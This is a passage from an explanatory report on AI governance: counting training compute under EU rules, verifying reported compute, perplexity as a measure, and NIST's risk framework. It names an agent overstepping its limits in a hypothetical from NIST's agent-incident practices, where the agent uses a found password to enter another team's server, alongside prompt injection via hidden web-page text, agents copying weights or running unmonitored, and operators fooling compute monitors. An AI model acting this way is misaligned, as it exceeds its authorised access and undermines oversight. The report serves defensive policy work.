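The Commission excludes publicly accessible synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. The developer in the example could therefore get back below the threshold by publishing its data set, without changing the model. Erben and colleagues would exclude most synthetic data, private or public, because it is reusable and an auditor would struggle to identify it in a data set. Their rule avoids the incentive to publish, but they acknowledge that it conflicts with the recital, which includes synthetic data generation in the count.

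### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Suppose the 100-billion-parameter model teaches a 10-billion-parameter student using a trillion tokens. The student's own training takes 6 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the Commission's 10²³ threshold. The teacher must also process every token to produce the answers the student imitates, which takes another 2 × 10²³ FLOP and puts the total above the threshold. Adding the teacher's original training would raise the total to about 9.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

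In distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs, Erben and colleagues would count the student's training and the teacher's forward passes, but not the teacher's training, which the Commission also leaves out. It is unclear whether the teacher's forward passes contribute "directly" to the student's parameter updates, as the narrower definition for the 10²³ threshold requires.

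The annex to the European Commission's guidelines explicitly excludes the compute used to train the teacher model from a distilled model's count, but some lawyers read the guidelines differently. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) concludes that a distilled or compressed model carries the compute of the original, so a smaller variant is still general-purpose if the larger one was. The guidelines give this reading some support, because they treat a provider's further development of a model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle and mention distillation by name. A company that distils its own models therefore has reason to ask the Commission which passage applies.

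### Reinforcement learning and auxiliary models

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. This stage once used little compute compared with pre-training, but its share has grown. Erben and colleagues estimate that one fine-tuning stage of Llama 3.1 405B took about 1% as much compute as its pre-training, while DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spent about 20% of the budget for its R1 model on the stages after pre-training.

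The design formula can miss much of this work, because generating an attempt takes a forward pass for every token before any learning happens. Suppose the developer in the worked example adds a reinforcement learning stage in which the model generates 1.5 trillion tokens and then trains on all of them. Training on the tokens brings the total from 9.0 × 10²⁴ to 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is still under the threshold. Generating them brings it to 1.02 × 10²⁵, so the model is over the threshold only if generation is counted.

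Counting only the training passes would miss more than 99% of the compute used to train AlphaGo Zero, an older system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. According to Erben and colleagues, searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while training on the resulting move took about 10¹¹. They include the search in their count because it produced positions suited to the model's current level of play, which would have been much less useful for training a different model.

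The European Commission doesn't list reinforcement learning, but its general rule for the 10²⁵ threshold covers compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The private attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning also resemble private synthetic data. Both points suggest that the compute used to generate the attempts counts. The Commission excludes the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score attempts, but doesn't say whether running those models counts.

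Erben and colleagues examine how to count the compute for Tülu 405B, which the research institute AllenAI trained using several auxiliary models. AllenAI collected answers to a set of prompts from Tülu and other models, and had another model grade them. It then paired better answers with worse ones and trained Tülu to prefer the better ones. Erben and colleagues exclude the compute used to produce the answers and grades, because other developers could reuse them. They count the final training and a calculation of how likely an earlier version of Tülu was to give each answer, which is useful only for training Tülu. The Commission's rule on private synthetic data could require the compute for the answers to be counted too. But a developer who obtained some answers from another company's model over the internet could not know how much compute that company had used.

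The part that Erben and colleagues count used about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute for the original model, yet it raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. A stage this small would fall within any plausible margin of error for the total, and even an exact count would be little help in judging how the stage changed the model.

### Merging and later fine-tuning

Developers sometimes combine the parameters of several trained models into one. The European Commission counts the compute used to produce all of the combined parameters. Erben and colleagues would do the same for models trained on different data, but would count the compute for any shared starting point only once. If a developer makes two specialised versions of the example model, using 6 × 10²³ FLOP for each, and then merges them, the total is 9.0 × 10²⁴ + 1.2 × 10²⁴ = 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Counting the shared 9.0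 × 10²⁴ FLOP twice would almost double the total.

They make an exception for a mixture-of-experts model built from existing models, for which they would count only the compute of the largest one. A combination of ten models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP each would count as 10²⁵ FLOP, whereas the Commission's rule gives 10²⁶. They reason that such a combination mostly draws on abilities its parts already have, but concede that a developer could use the exception to hide compute. The Forum treats parts as one model only if they have been trained together, so a chatbot and a separately trained safety filter count as two models even if customers always use them as a pair.

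Fine-tuning can continue long after a model's release. If the original provider does the fine-tuning, the Commission adds that compute to the same model's total, so the example model could cross the threshold a year after launch. To avoid assessing many similar versions, the Forum would have developers report only the best variant of each underlying model in a fixed period, such as six months.

Under the Commission's indicative test, a company that fine-tunes another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model, with legal duties for it, if the fine-tuning used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the example model, a third is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 5 trillion tokens of further training. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of a legal threshold. For a model that is not in the higher-risk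 class, this is a third of 10²³ FLOP, which the company would reach after about 56 billion tokens. A provider that does not disclose its compute figure can therefore lower the limit for its customers about ninetyfold.

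## Can a reported compute figure be checked, and what would it show?

When a developer tells a regulator that training a model took 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the regulator usually has only the developer's word for it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no independent technical way to verify reported compute in the EU's AI Act, a 2023 US executive order that President Trump later revoked, or Britain's voluntary arrangements.

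Outsiders could check the figure in several ways, from reading a company's records to putting a counter inside every chip. Ansari rates the readiness of twenty hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The mechanisms most needed for a treaty between rival states are the least mature. A regulator overseeing a domestic company can do more with simple methods, because it can demand documents and punish false statements.

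### Company, cloud and purchase records

The least intrusive check is to read the developer's own logs. They show which chips ran each job and for how long, and the training code gives the numbers of parameters and tokens, so an auditor can calculate the total in two ways, from the hardware and from the design. Companies could start now. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) says that a company can track how it divides its compute among its activities relatively easily, and suggests that governments set up confidential reporting of this information.

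However, the auditor has to trust the logs. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give the example of a company with its own data centre that declares 80% of its compute as inference and 20% as training, when the whole site is training one model. A lie of that size would probably need accomplices. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore include whistleblower programmes and staff interviews in their verification plan. Both need little preparation, but their effectiveness depends on how many employees know the truth and how loyal they are to the company.

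If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider already keeps separate records of the type and number of chips, the hours of use, the network layout and the power draw, partly for billing and fraud detection. Ansari rates these records as currently deployable. An auditor who relies on them has to trust the provider, which is less reassuring if the provider and the developer belong to the same corporate group.

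A bill also gives only an upper limit on the compute used. The developer in the earlier worked example used 8,192 chips for 38 days, or about 7.5 million chip-hours. At full speed those chips would have performed 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the actual total could be above or below the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. A bill for fewer than 2.8 million hours on the same chips, at the same peak speed, would show that the run was below the threshold if the developer had used no other chips.

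Purchase records set a similar limit for developers that own their hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners.

### Making the totals add up

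Records are more useful when they cover everything a company's chips did. In compute accounting, a developer declares all the uses of its chips over a period, and these have to add up to the chips' total capacity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the aim as showing that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run.

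Suppose a company has 20,000 chips and accounts for 90 days of their time:

| Use | Chip-days |
|---|---|
| Declared training runs | 600,000 |
| Inference for customers | 1,050,000 |
| Idle or under repair | 90,000 |
| Unexplained | 60,000 |
| Total capacity | 1,800,000 |

A chip with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s can perform at most 8.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day. The unexplained time therefore allows at most 5.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is too little for a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP. But if a tenth of the time declared as inference was spent on training, the limit rises to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is enough for such a run. An auditor therefore has to check the declared uses as well as the unexplained time.

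Even an honest compute report leaves some chip capacity unexplained. A training run at 34% utilisation leaves about two-thirds of the chips' theoretical speed unused. Most of that is ordinary waiting and overhead, but to rule out other work on the same chips, an auditor has to estimate how efficiently the job could have run. Baker and colleagues list making this estimate as an open research problem.

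Compute accounting also depends on the auditor knowing about every data centre. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. At 40% of peak speed, that many chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month. A company that files accounts and buys chips openly would probably struggle to hide a site of that size from its own government, so hidden sites are mainly a problem for treaties.

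### Re-running part of the work

A verifier can check a declared training run by repeating part of it. During training, the developer records a hash of each checkpoint. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing the file would almost certainly change the hash, so the developer cannot swap in a different checkpoint later. The verifier picks a random interval between two checkpoints, loads the first, runs the declared training code on the declared data, and compares the result with the second checkpoint. Rounding can differ slightly between runs, so the verifier may have to accept a close match.

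Random selection lets a verifier check a run by repeating only a small part of it. If a developer has divided a run into 1,000 intervals and misdescribed 100 of them, a verifier who repeats 30 has about a 4% chance of missing every false one (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04) and uses about 3% of the original compute. This check shows that the developer did the work it declared, but it doesn't rule out undeclared work, so the verifier still needs the accounts.

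The verifier needs the model, the code and the data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart propose verifying in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak them, which they call "a tall order" between rival states. A domestic regulator could perhaps use a secure room at the developer's site. Baker and colleagues also want better tests to detect code and data designed to pass a partial re-run.

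### Sensors on power and network traffic

Sensors can provide evidence without access to the developer's code. Power meters are already common in data centres, and large training runs draw a lot of power for weeks. Training BLOOM, a language model from 2022, drew about 150 kilowatts on average. Ansari rates power monitoring as ready for detecting heavy computing but not yet for identifying AI training, because a climate simulation can look much the same on a meter. Programs that also use network and chip data have recognised training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but researchers have not systematically tested them against attempts to disguise training.

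Recognising a training run is easier than measuring its size. In a 2026 experiment, a researcher tried to estimate training FLOP from the chips' power draw, their memory activity and the traffic between them. The experiment used two NVIDIA V100 chips, which are several generations old, to run small jobs that imitated the training of a language model. The researcher ran 88 configurations that varied model size, text length and other settings. The estimator was fitted on two-thirds of them and tested on the rest, and this was repeated with 200 random splits. The researcher took a count based on the mathematical operations in the code as the true value.

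The best version of the estimator, a small neural network, had a median error of 10.4%. A simple formula that used only power came close, at 12.9%, and adding the other two signals made it less accurate. If that holds in real data centres, ordinary power meters might provide most of the useful information.

The median error rose to about 25% when the operator tried to mislead the estimator, and the largest underestimate was 41%. An underestimate that large would make a run of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP appear to be 8.9 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU threshold. The true figure would be about 69% above the estimate, whereas the Commission's margin for developers' own estimates is 30%. Sensors of this quality could reveal that a developer had reported only a tenth of its compute, but they could not settle whether a run near the threshold had crossed it.

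The test also used only two old chips, so its results may not hold for a cluster of tens of thousands. The same person designed both the estimator and the attempts to mislead it, and a separate opponent might have found more effective ones. However, a regulator could combine the sensors with billing records and partial re-running, and a false report would then have to be consistent with all three.

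### Counters inside chips

The most intrusive method is to have the chips count their own operations. NVIDIA's H100 already has performance counters that record FLOP, memory use and network traffic, which engineers use for debugging. Ansari considers these counters the weakest option against a dishonest operator because firmware, the low-level software on the chip, can access them. A regulator could use them only where it already trusts the operator.

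*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stronger design called flexHEG. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which handles all data going in and out. Whenever the chip sends out a result, the guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt recording how much computation went into it. If several chips contributed to a result, another guarantee processor can combine their receipts into one for the total FLOP. It can then certify only that the total was below some limit, so the regulator learns whether the model crossed the threshold without seeing the exact figure or the model's design.

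Adding up running totals would count some work twice. Suppose chip A does 5 units of work and sends the result to B and C. B does 3 more units and C does 4, and both send their results to D, which does 2. If each chip passed on a single running total, D would add 8 from B, 9 from C and its own 2 to get 19. But the chips did only 14 units of work, because A's 5 appear in both totals. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, each receipt lists every chip separately, so D keeps one entry per chip (5 for A, 3 for B, 4 for C and 2 for D). The list for a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data such chips exchange.

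Data from outside is harder to deal with because it may contain the results of earlier computation, as synthetic text does. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could inspect the data and vouch for its origin. Another option is to delay the data's entry.

Even a perfect receipt could differ from a correct legal report. The receipt totals all the computation that could have influenced the model, so for a distilled model it could include the teacher's training, which the European Commission excludes. A chip counter also records hardware FLOP, including repeated work. In the earlier example, it would show 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the developer had correctly reported 9.0 × 10²⁴. Before anyone can enforce a threshold with chip counters, someone has to write the counting rules in a form that the guarantee processors can apply.

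In April 2026, Ansari still placed on-chip metering in the "requires R&D" category. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantee hardware would displace older ones in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer starts work. Adding a device to existing chips could be faster, and Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that one version might take less than two years to design and test. The same hardware could also block computations that its controllers had not approved, so Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to agree before anyone uses such powers.

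### What a correct figure would show

Legislators mostly care about training compute because they use it as a proxy for a model's capabilities. The case for doing so starts with scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, give a widely used one:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and researchers estimate A, B, α and β from experiments. If β were 0.3, for example, ten times as many tokens would halve the last term. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer who uses more of it sensibly gets a lower loss. Models with a lower loss generally do better at practical tasks.

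Compute also has practical advantages for a regulator. A developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. Large clusters are hard to conceal, and governments can restrict the sale of chips.

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite estimates that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year. Performance that took 10²⁵ FLOP to reach would take 2.5 × 10²⁴ two years later at the slower rate, and 2.8 × 10²³ at the faster one. Increasingly capable models therefore fall below a fixed threshold, even if every developer reports accurately. These are smaller models that match earlier leading ones. The largest models stay above the threshold because the compute used for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year.

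Much of the improvement may come from data, which a count of operations does not measure. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using different combinations of publicly known methods and data sets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data gave a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency, and newer methods gave a 3.7-fold gain. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a millionth of the EU threshold, so the balance could differ for frontier models.

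Compute used at inference further weakens the link between training compute and capability. A model often does better when it works through a problem in many steps, or tries several answers and picks one, than when it answers at once. Each doubling of inference compute can bring roughly the same gain. The training compute figure is the same whether the model runs as a quick chatbot or in a system that works on a problem for hours.

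Reinforcement learning poses a different problem. The Commission's broad rule probably includes the compute it uses, but a unit of compute may add much more capability at this stage than in pre-training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, which suggests a link but does not establish the cause.

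### Perplexity as another yardstick

One response to these objections is to measure how well the model learned instead of how much computation went into it. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity. Pachocki argues that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict a very large body of data.

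Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is the fourth root of 2 × 4 × 4 × 8, which is 4, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss in the scaling law above. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay within them until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone.

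OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026, by about 0.156 a year.

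Under the scaling law, if compute grew by the same factor every year, the loss would fall more and more slowly, so steady growth in compute cannot explain the acceleration. OpenAI may have made training much more efficient, in which case a regulator who watched only compute would have missed much of the change. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum commenter gw (2026) suggests instead that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and accumulated computing capacity at once. A compute count would have shown part of that change. Training-compute figures for the same 13 models would help distinguish the two explanations.

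*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter who considers perplexity a much better measure than compute alone because it reflects gains in efficiency. But perplexity leaves out everything after pre-training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

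Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. According to Lorica's summary, a cap on pre-training would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Developers could also use the wait to find better training methods, then advance quickly when the limit rose.

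Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that, among reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved about half as fast as the best such models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result would hold under a cap, because developers would then put more effort into the later stages.

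A developer could also make a model look less capable than it is by raising its perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones, and say that auditors would have to read the training code and data to find them. They still support the proposal as a first standard that developers could improve over time.

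Checking a reported perplexity would therefore require inspections at least as intrusive as those for compute. Developers can forecast a model's loss from smaller training runs, but an outsider would have to rely on their unpublished experiments to check the forecast. Chips and hours are easier for an outsider to count, which is a reason to keep a compute threshold for deciding which models to examine, even if the threshold does little to predict how capable they will be.

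## What does NIST ask organisations to do about AI risk?

Regulators can use training compute to decide which models to examine, but companies also have to decide how to handle the risks of the AI they build or buy. The US government's main advice on this is NIST's voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). Congress directed NIST to write it in 2020, and NIST released it after three workshops and public comments on two drafts.

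NIST wrote its AI Risk Management Framework for anyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. A hospital that buys a system for sorting X-rays can follow it, and so can the company that trained the system. The framework describes the results that good risk management should produce, and leaves organisations to choose their own methods and decide how much risk to accept. NIST has since added more specific guidance on generative AI, security and AI agents.

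### Risk and trustworthiness

NIST defines risk as a combined measure of how likely an event is and how large its consequences would be. The consequences can be good or bad, but most of the framework deals with harm to people, organisations and ecosystems.

Suppose the hospital takes 40,000 chest X-rays a year, and the system wrongly marks an urgent one as routine once in every 2,000 scans. That makes 20 delayed diagnoses a year. The hospital could reduce the risk by switching to a system that makes fewer errors. It could also have a radiologist look at every "routine" scan the same day, which would leave the number of errors unchanged but make each one less harmful.

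Whether 20 such errors a year are acceptable depends on the hospital's risk tolerance, which NIST does not prescribe. NIST comes closest to setting a limit in the framework when it states that development and deployment should stop safely if a risk is unacceptable, for instance when severe harm is already occurring. NIST also acknowledges that experts have not agreed on robust ways to measure AI risk. A system that does well in a laboratory may do worse on a ward, and a hospital that buys one may not know how the supplier tested it.

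The framework's other main idea is trustworthiness. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes a trustworthy system as valid and reliable, meaning that it does its intended job accurately and consistently. It is also safe, and it can withstand attacks and recover from failures. Users can find out how it works and what its results mean, and someone is accountable for it. It protects privacy and treats people fairly, including by controlling harmful bias. These qualities can conflict. If the hospital deletes patients' personal details to protect their privacy, it may be unable to check whether the system works equally well for men and women. NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other qualities, but lets organisations decide how to balance the qualities for each use.

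### The four functions

The practical part of the framework, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), has four functions, which NIST divides into 19 categories and 72 subcategories.

| Function | What the organisation does | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, assigns responsibilities and trains staff | 6 | 19 |
| Map | Works out what the system is for, who will use it and whom it could affect | 5 | 18 |
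| Measure | Tests the system and tracks its risks | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Decides how to treat each risk and responds when something goes wrong | 4 | 13 |

Each category describes a broad result, and its subcategories describe narrower ones. Govern 2, for example, is about accountability. Under its three subcategories, the organisation documents who does what and trains its staff and partners, and its executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk.

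At the hospital, the work might begin with an inventory of every AI system in use (Govern 1.6). Under Map, staff would write down what the X-ray system is for, how radiologists will oversee it, and how likely and how serious each possible harm is. They could then make a first decision on whether to go ahead. Under Measure, they would test the system in conditions similar to those on the wards, since a system trained on images from one make of scanner may do worse on another. Under Manage, they would choose to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept each high-priority risk, and make sure somebody has the means and the responsibility to switch the system off.

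NIST expects most organisations to start with Govern and Map, then work through the functions repeatedly as the system and its uses change. It does not expect every organisation to apply every subcategory, and it states that the actions "do not constitute a checklist".

Some subcategories are easier for an outsider to check than others. An auditor can check whether a company has an inventory of its AI systems. But Govern 4.1 calls for policies and practices that foster "a critical thinking and safety-first mindset", and two competent auditors could easily disagree about whether a company has them.

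### From one subcategory to a file of evidence

Measure 2.12 is the subcategory closest to compute reporting. To achieve it, an organisation assesses and documents the "environmental impact and sustainability of AI model training and management activities", as identified under Map.

The AI RMF Playbook, NIST's online companion to the framework, has suggestions for every subcategory. In the entry for Measure 2.12, reproduced on the website myctrl.tools, NIST suggests that organisations choose indicators of energy use, water use or greenhouse gas emissions, set a measurable baseline, and weigh the system's performance against its environmental impact. The entry also mentions less direct harm from mining raw materials, transporting hardware and recycling electronic waste.

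The developer in the earlier sections trained a model on 8,192 chips for 38 days. If each chip and its share of the server drew one kilowatt, the computers used about 7.5 GWh. At a PUE of 1.2, the whole data centre used about 9 GWh for the run. On a grid that emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kWh, the run caused about 3,600 tonnes of emissions. The developer would have good evidence for Measure 2.12 if it kept the meter readings, the source of the grid figure, the calculation, and the minutes of a meeting at which managers compared the result with that of their previous model.

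But NIST doesn't specify a unit or set a limit. Another developer could record only the litres of cooling water, or only its emissions after subtracting renewable energy purchases, a figure that might be close to zero. A third could use ten times as much electricity, document it carefully and achieve the subcategory just as well.

None of these developers would have to calculate a FLOP figure. But the first developer's energy calculation uses the number of chips and the hours they ran, which are two of the four numbers an auditor would need for the hardware method. The chip's peak speed is usually public, so only utilisation would be missing. The second developer's water bill would be almost useless for estimating FLOP.

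### Profiles for particular uses

A profile applies the framework to a particular setting or technology. In July 2024 NIST released one for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The Generative AI Profile describes twelve risks that this technology creates or makes worse. One is confabulation, in which a model confidently states something false. Others include help with making chemical or biological weapons, leaks of personal data, and the mass production of misleading content.

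The profile suggests more than 200 actions, each linked to a subcategory of the framework. Under Measure 2.12, NIST suggests measuring or estimating the energy and water used to train, fine-tune and deploy a model. It also suggests comparing the resources a model needs at inference with the extra resources needed in training. For example, training a small model for longer than usual so that it matches a larger one uses more electricity at the start but less for each answer. NIST also suggests checking whether carbon offsets work. The profile makes Measure 2.12 much more concrete, but developers still choose their own units and decide how much energy is too much.

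NIST wrote the Generative AI Profile under a 2023 executive order that is no longer in force, but in June 2026 it still listed the profile on its web page *AI Risk Management Framework*.

A profile for critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water supplies, is at a much earlier stage. On 7 April 2026 NIST released a concept note describing the planned profile, so operators have nothing to follow yet. The finished profile will direct them to risk-management practices to consider when they use AI. Operators in one sector often have similar equipment and fear similar failures, so NIST could set firmer limits in a sector profile than in a general framework.

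### The revision

On 23 July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that told NIST to revise the AI RMF and remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

Of these topics, diversity, equity and inclusion is the easiest to find in the Core. Govern 3 prioritises workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, and Map 1.2 asks for teams that reflect demographic diversity. None of the 72 subcategories contains the words "misinformation" or "climate change". Measure 2.12 mentions environmental impact, but NIST could keep it and still follow the instruction literally. The Playbook entry for Measure 2.12 is more likely to be affected because it includes indicators for greenhouse gases. NIST plans to update the Playbook after it has revised the framework.

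In mid-2026 many websites were already describing an "AI RMF 2.0", but NIST had not published one, and its pages still described the revision as in progress. The first official text with that number is the draft SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which NIST released for public comment on 9 December 2026. The diagram with the announcement still shows Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The draft could change after the comments, and version 1.0 remains the only finished version, so a company that promises in a contract to follow the framework should state which version it means.

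### When an AI agent does something unauthorised

In version 1.0, NIST asks organisations to track incidents and recover from them, but it wrote that version before companies were training agents that can work for hours with little supervision. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test such agents. Two cover preparation, two detection, two response, one recovery and three reporting.

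The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent breaks its operator's limits by taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. For example, if a developer asks an agent to fix a bug and the agent uses a password it finds to enter another team's server, that is a control incident even if the agent does no damage there. If the agent tries the password but a monitor blocks it, that is a near-miss. If an attacker had told the agent to use the password through a hidden instruction in a web page, the agencies would treat the action as instructed. The action would not in itself make the event a control incident, but the developer would still have a cybersecurity incident.

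Developers preparing for incidents should expect agents to find and exploit security weaknesses frequently. The agencies recommend giving an agent access only to what its task requires, and using single-use computers where possible. Developers should also look for ways an agent could copy the model's parameters or run the model unmonitored. They should have both people and AI systems test their controls, but use AI only where an agent that overstepped its task could not harm critical systems.

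After an incident, the developer should preserve the evidence and verify that its containment works before it restarts the agent. It should also coordinate with anyone affected, notify the government and share information with the public. The agencies want developers to have criteria for scoring severity before an incident happens, but they leave work on severity scores for the future. Until there is a shared scale, one company may treat an event as an emergency while another would record it as minor.

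NIST had begun to collect views on these problems in May, at a workshop with more than 400 participants. According to the bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST's report on the workshop, IR 8621, covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The report also examines who should do what after an incident. For example, a hospital may buy an AI agent from a software firm that built it on another company's model. If the agent deletes the hospital's records, each of the three organisations may hold only part of the evidence. The report sets no practices of its own, but NIST's plans include clarifying these responsibilities and updating SP 800-61, its guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents.

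### Security, misuse and evaluation

The Cyber AI Profile, which NIST released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies NIST's older and widely used Cybersecurity Framework to AI. NIST asks organisations to secure their own AI systems, consider using AI in their cyber defence, and prepare for attackers who use AI. For each aim, NIST proposes which of the framework's existing outcomes to prioritise.

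In November 2026 NIST published drafts in a new series of Special Publications numbered 2400. NIST (2026) describes one of them, SP 2400-102, which covers adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that make AI systems misbehave or reveal secrets. The draft classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life when they happen. It focuses on attacks against agents, and also describes ways to limit the damage. Its main purpose is to provide a shared vocabulary that later standards and guides can use, so that two companies reporting a "poisoning attack" mean the same thing.

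NIST published a first draft of its guidance on misuse, AI 800-1, in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. The guidance covers how developers of the most capable models should manage the risk that people will use them to cause serious harm. It asks developers to anticipate how people might misuse a model, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, and make sure they have managed that risk before release. Measurement is the difficult step, and SP 2400-801, another of NIST's November drafts, covers one way to do it.

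That draft is about uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using AI. Suppose an evaluator gives 60 people without laboratory training a difficult biology task. Half may use an AI model and half only an ordinary search engine. If 12 people in the first group succeed and 6 in the second, the success rate is 40% with the model and 20% without it. One company might report this as a gain of 20 percentage points and another as a doubling. The result would also depend on how long the participants had and how well they knew how to use the model. Shared practices would let evaluators compare such studies, but somebody would still have to decide how much uplift makes a model too dangerous to release.

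NIST itself has also started testing models' performance. In July, Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST's AI Technology Evaluation would provide exclusive data for grading models in selected areas. If developers have not seen the data, they cannot train their models on it, so high scores are more likely to reflect real ability.

### Whether anyone can audit the framework

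Critics of voluntary frameworks often say that an auditor cannot fail a company against a text that sets no criteria for passing. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, makes a similar complaint about AI oversight in general. It objects that companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. Without a common measure, it argues, regulators cannot set requirements and examiners cannot enforce them.

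Its remedy is a hazard scale like those for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. NIST and other agencies would have six months to define the levels and the safeguards for each, and independent examiners would work inside the companies. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. These risks are a small part of what the AI RMF covers, and the hospital's X-ray system would probably not appear on the scale.

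NIST argues for flexibility because it intends the framework for organisations of every size and sector. No single error rate would suit both a film recommender and a system that reads X-rays. A small firm might also ignore a framework that required all 72 subcategories, but it could start with ten. NIST tells organisations to borrow "as many – or as few" of the Playbook's suggestions as apply to them.

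This is a good reason not to put numbers in a general framework, but leaving them out doesn't help an outsider who wants to know whether a particular company is careful. In Measure 2.6, for example, NIST asks an organisation to demonstrate that a system is safe and that the remaining risk does not exceed its own risk tolerance. If one hospital tolerates 10 delayed diagnoses a year and another tolerates 50, a system that causes 20 fails at the first and passes at the second. An auditor could confirm both results without learning whether either limit was sensible.

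A company can follow the AI RMF without an outside check. Measure 1.3 calls for regular assessments that involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. The lack of an outside check matters more where a law refers to the AI RMF, because a company may then gain a legal benefit by claiming to follow the framework, even if nobody independent has examined that claim.

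Organisations can set the missing limits themselves. The hospital's contract could require the system to miss no more than one urgent case in 4,000 scans when tested on the hospital's own images. An auditor could then pass or fail the system against the contract, and the hospital could use the framework to decide what the contract should cover. A company that wants its overall management of AI certified needs a standard written as requirements, such as ISO/IEC 42001, parts of which correspond to the AI RMF.

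## What does ISO/IEC 42001 require of an organisation?

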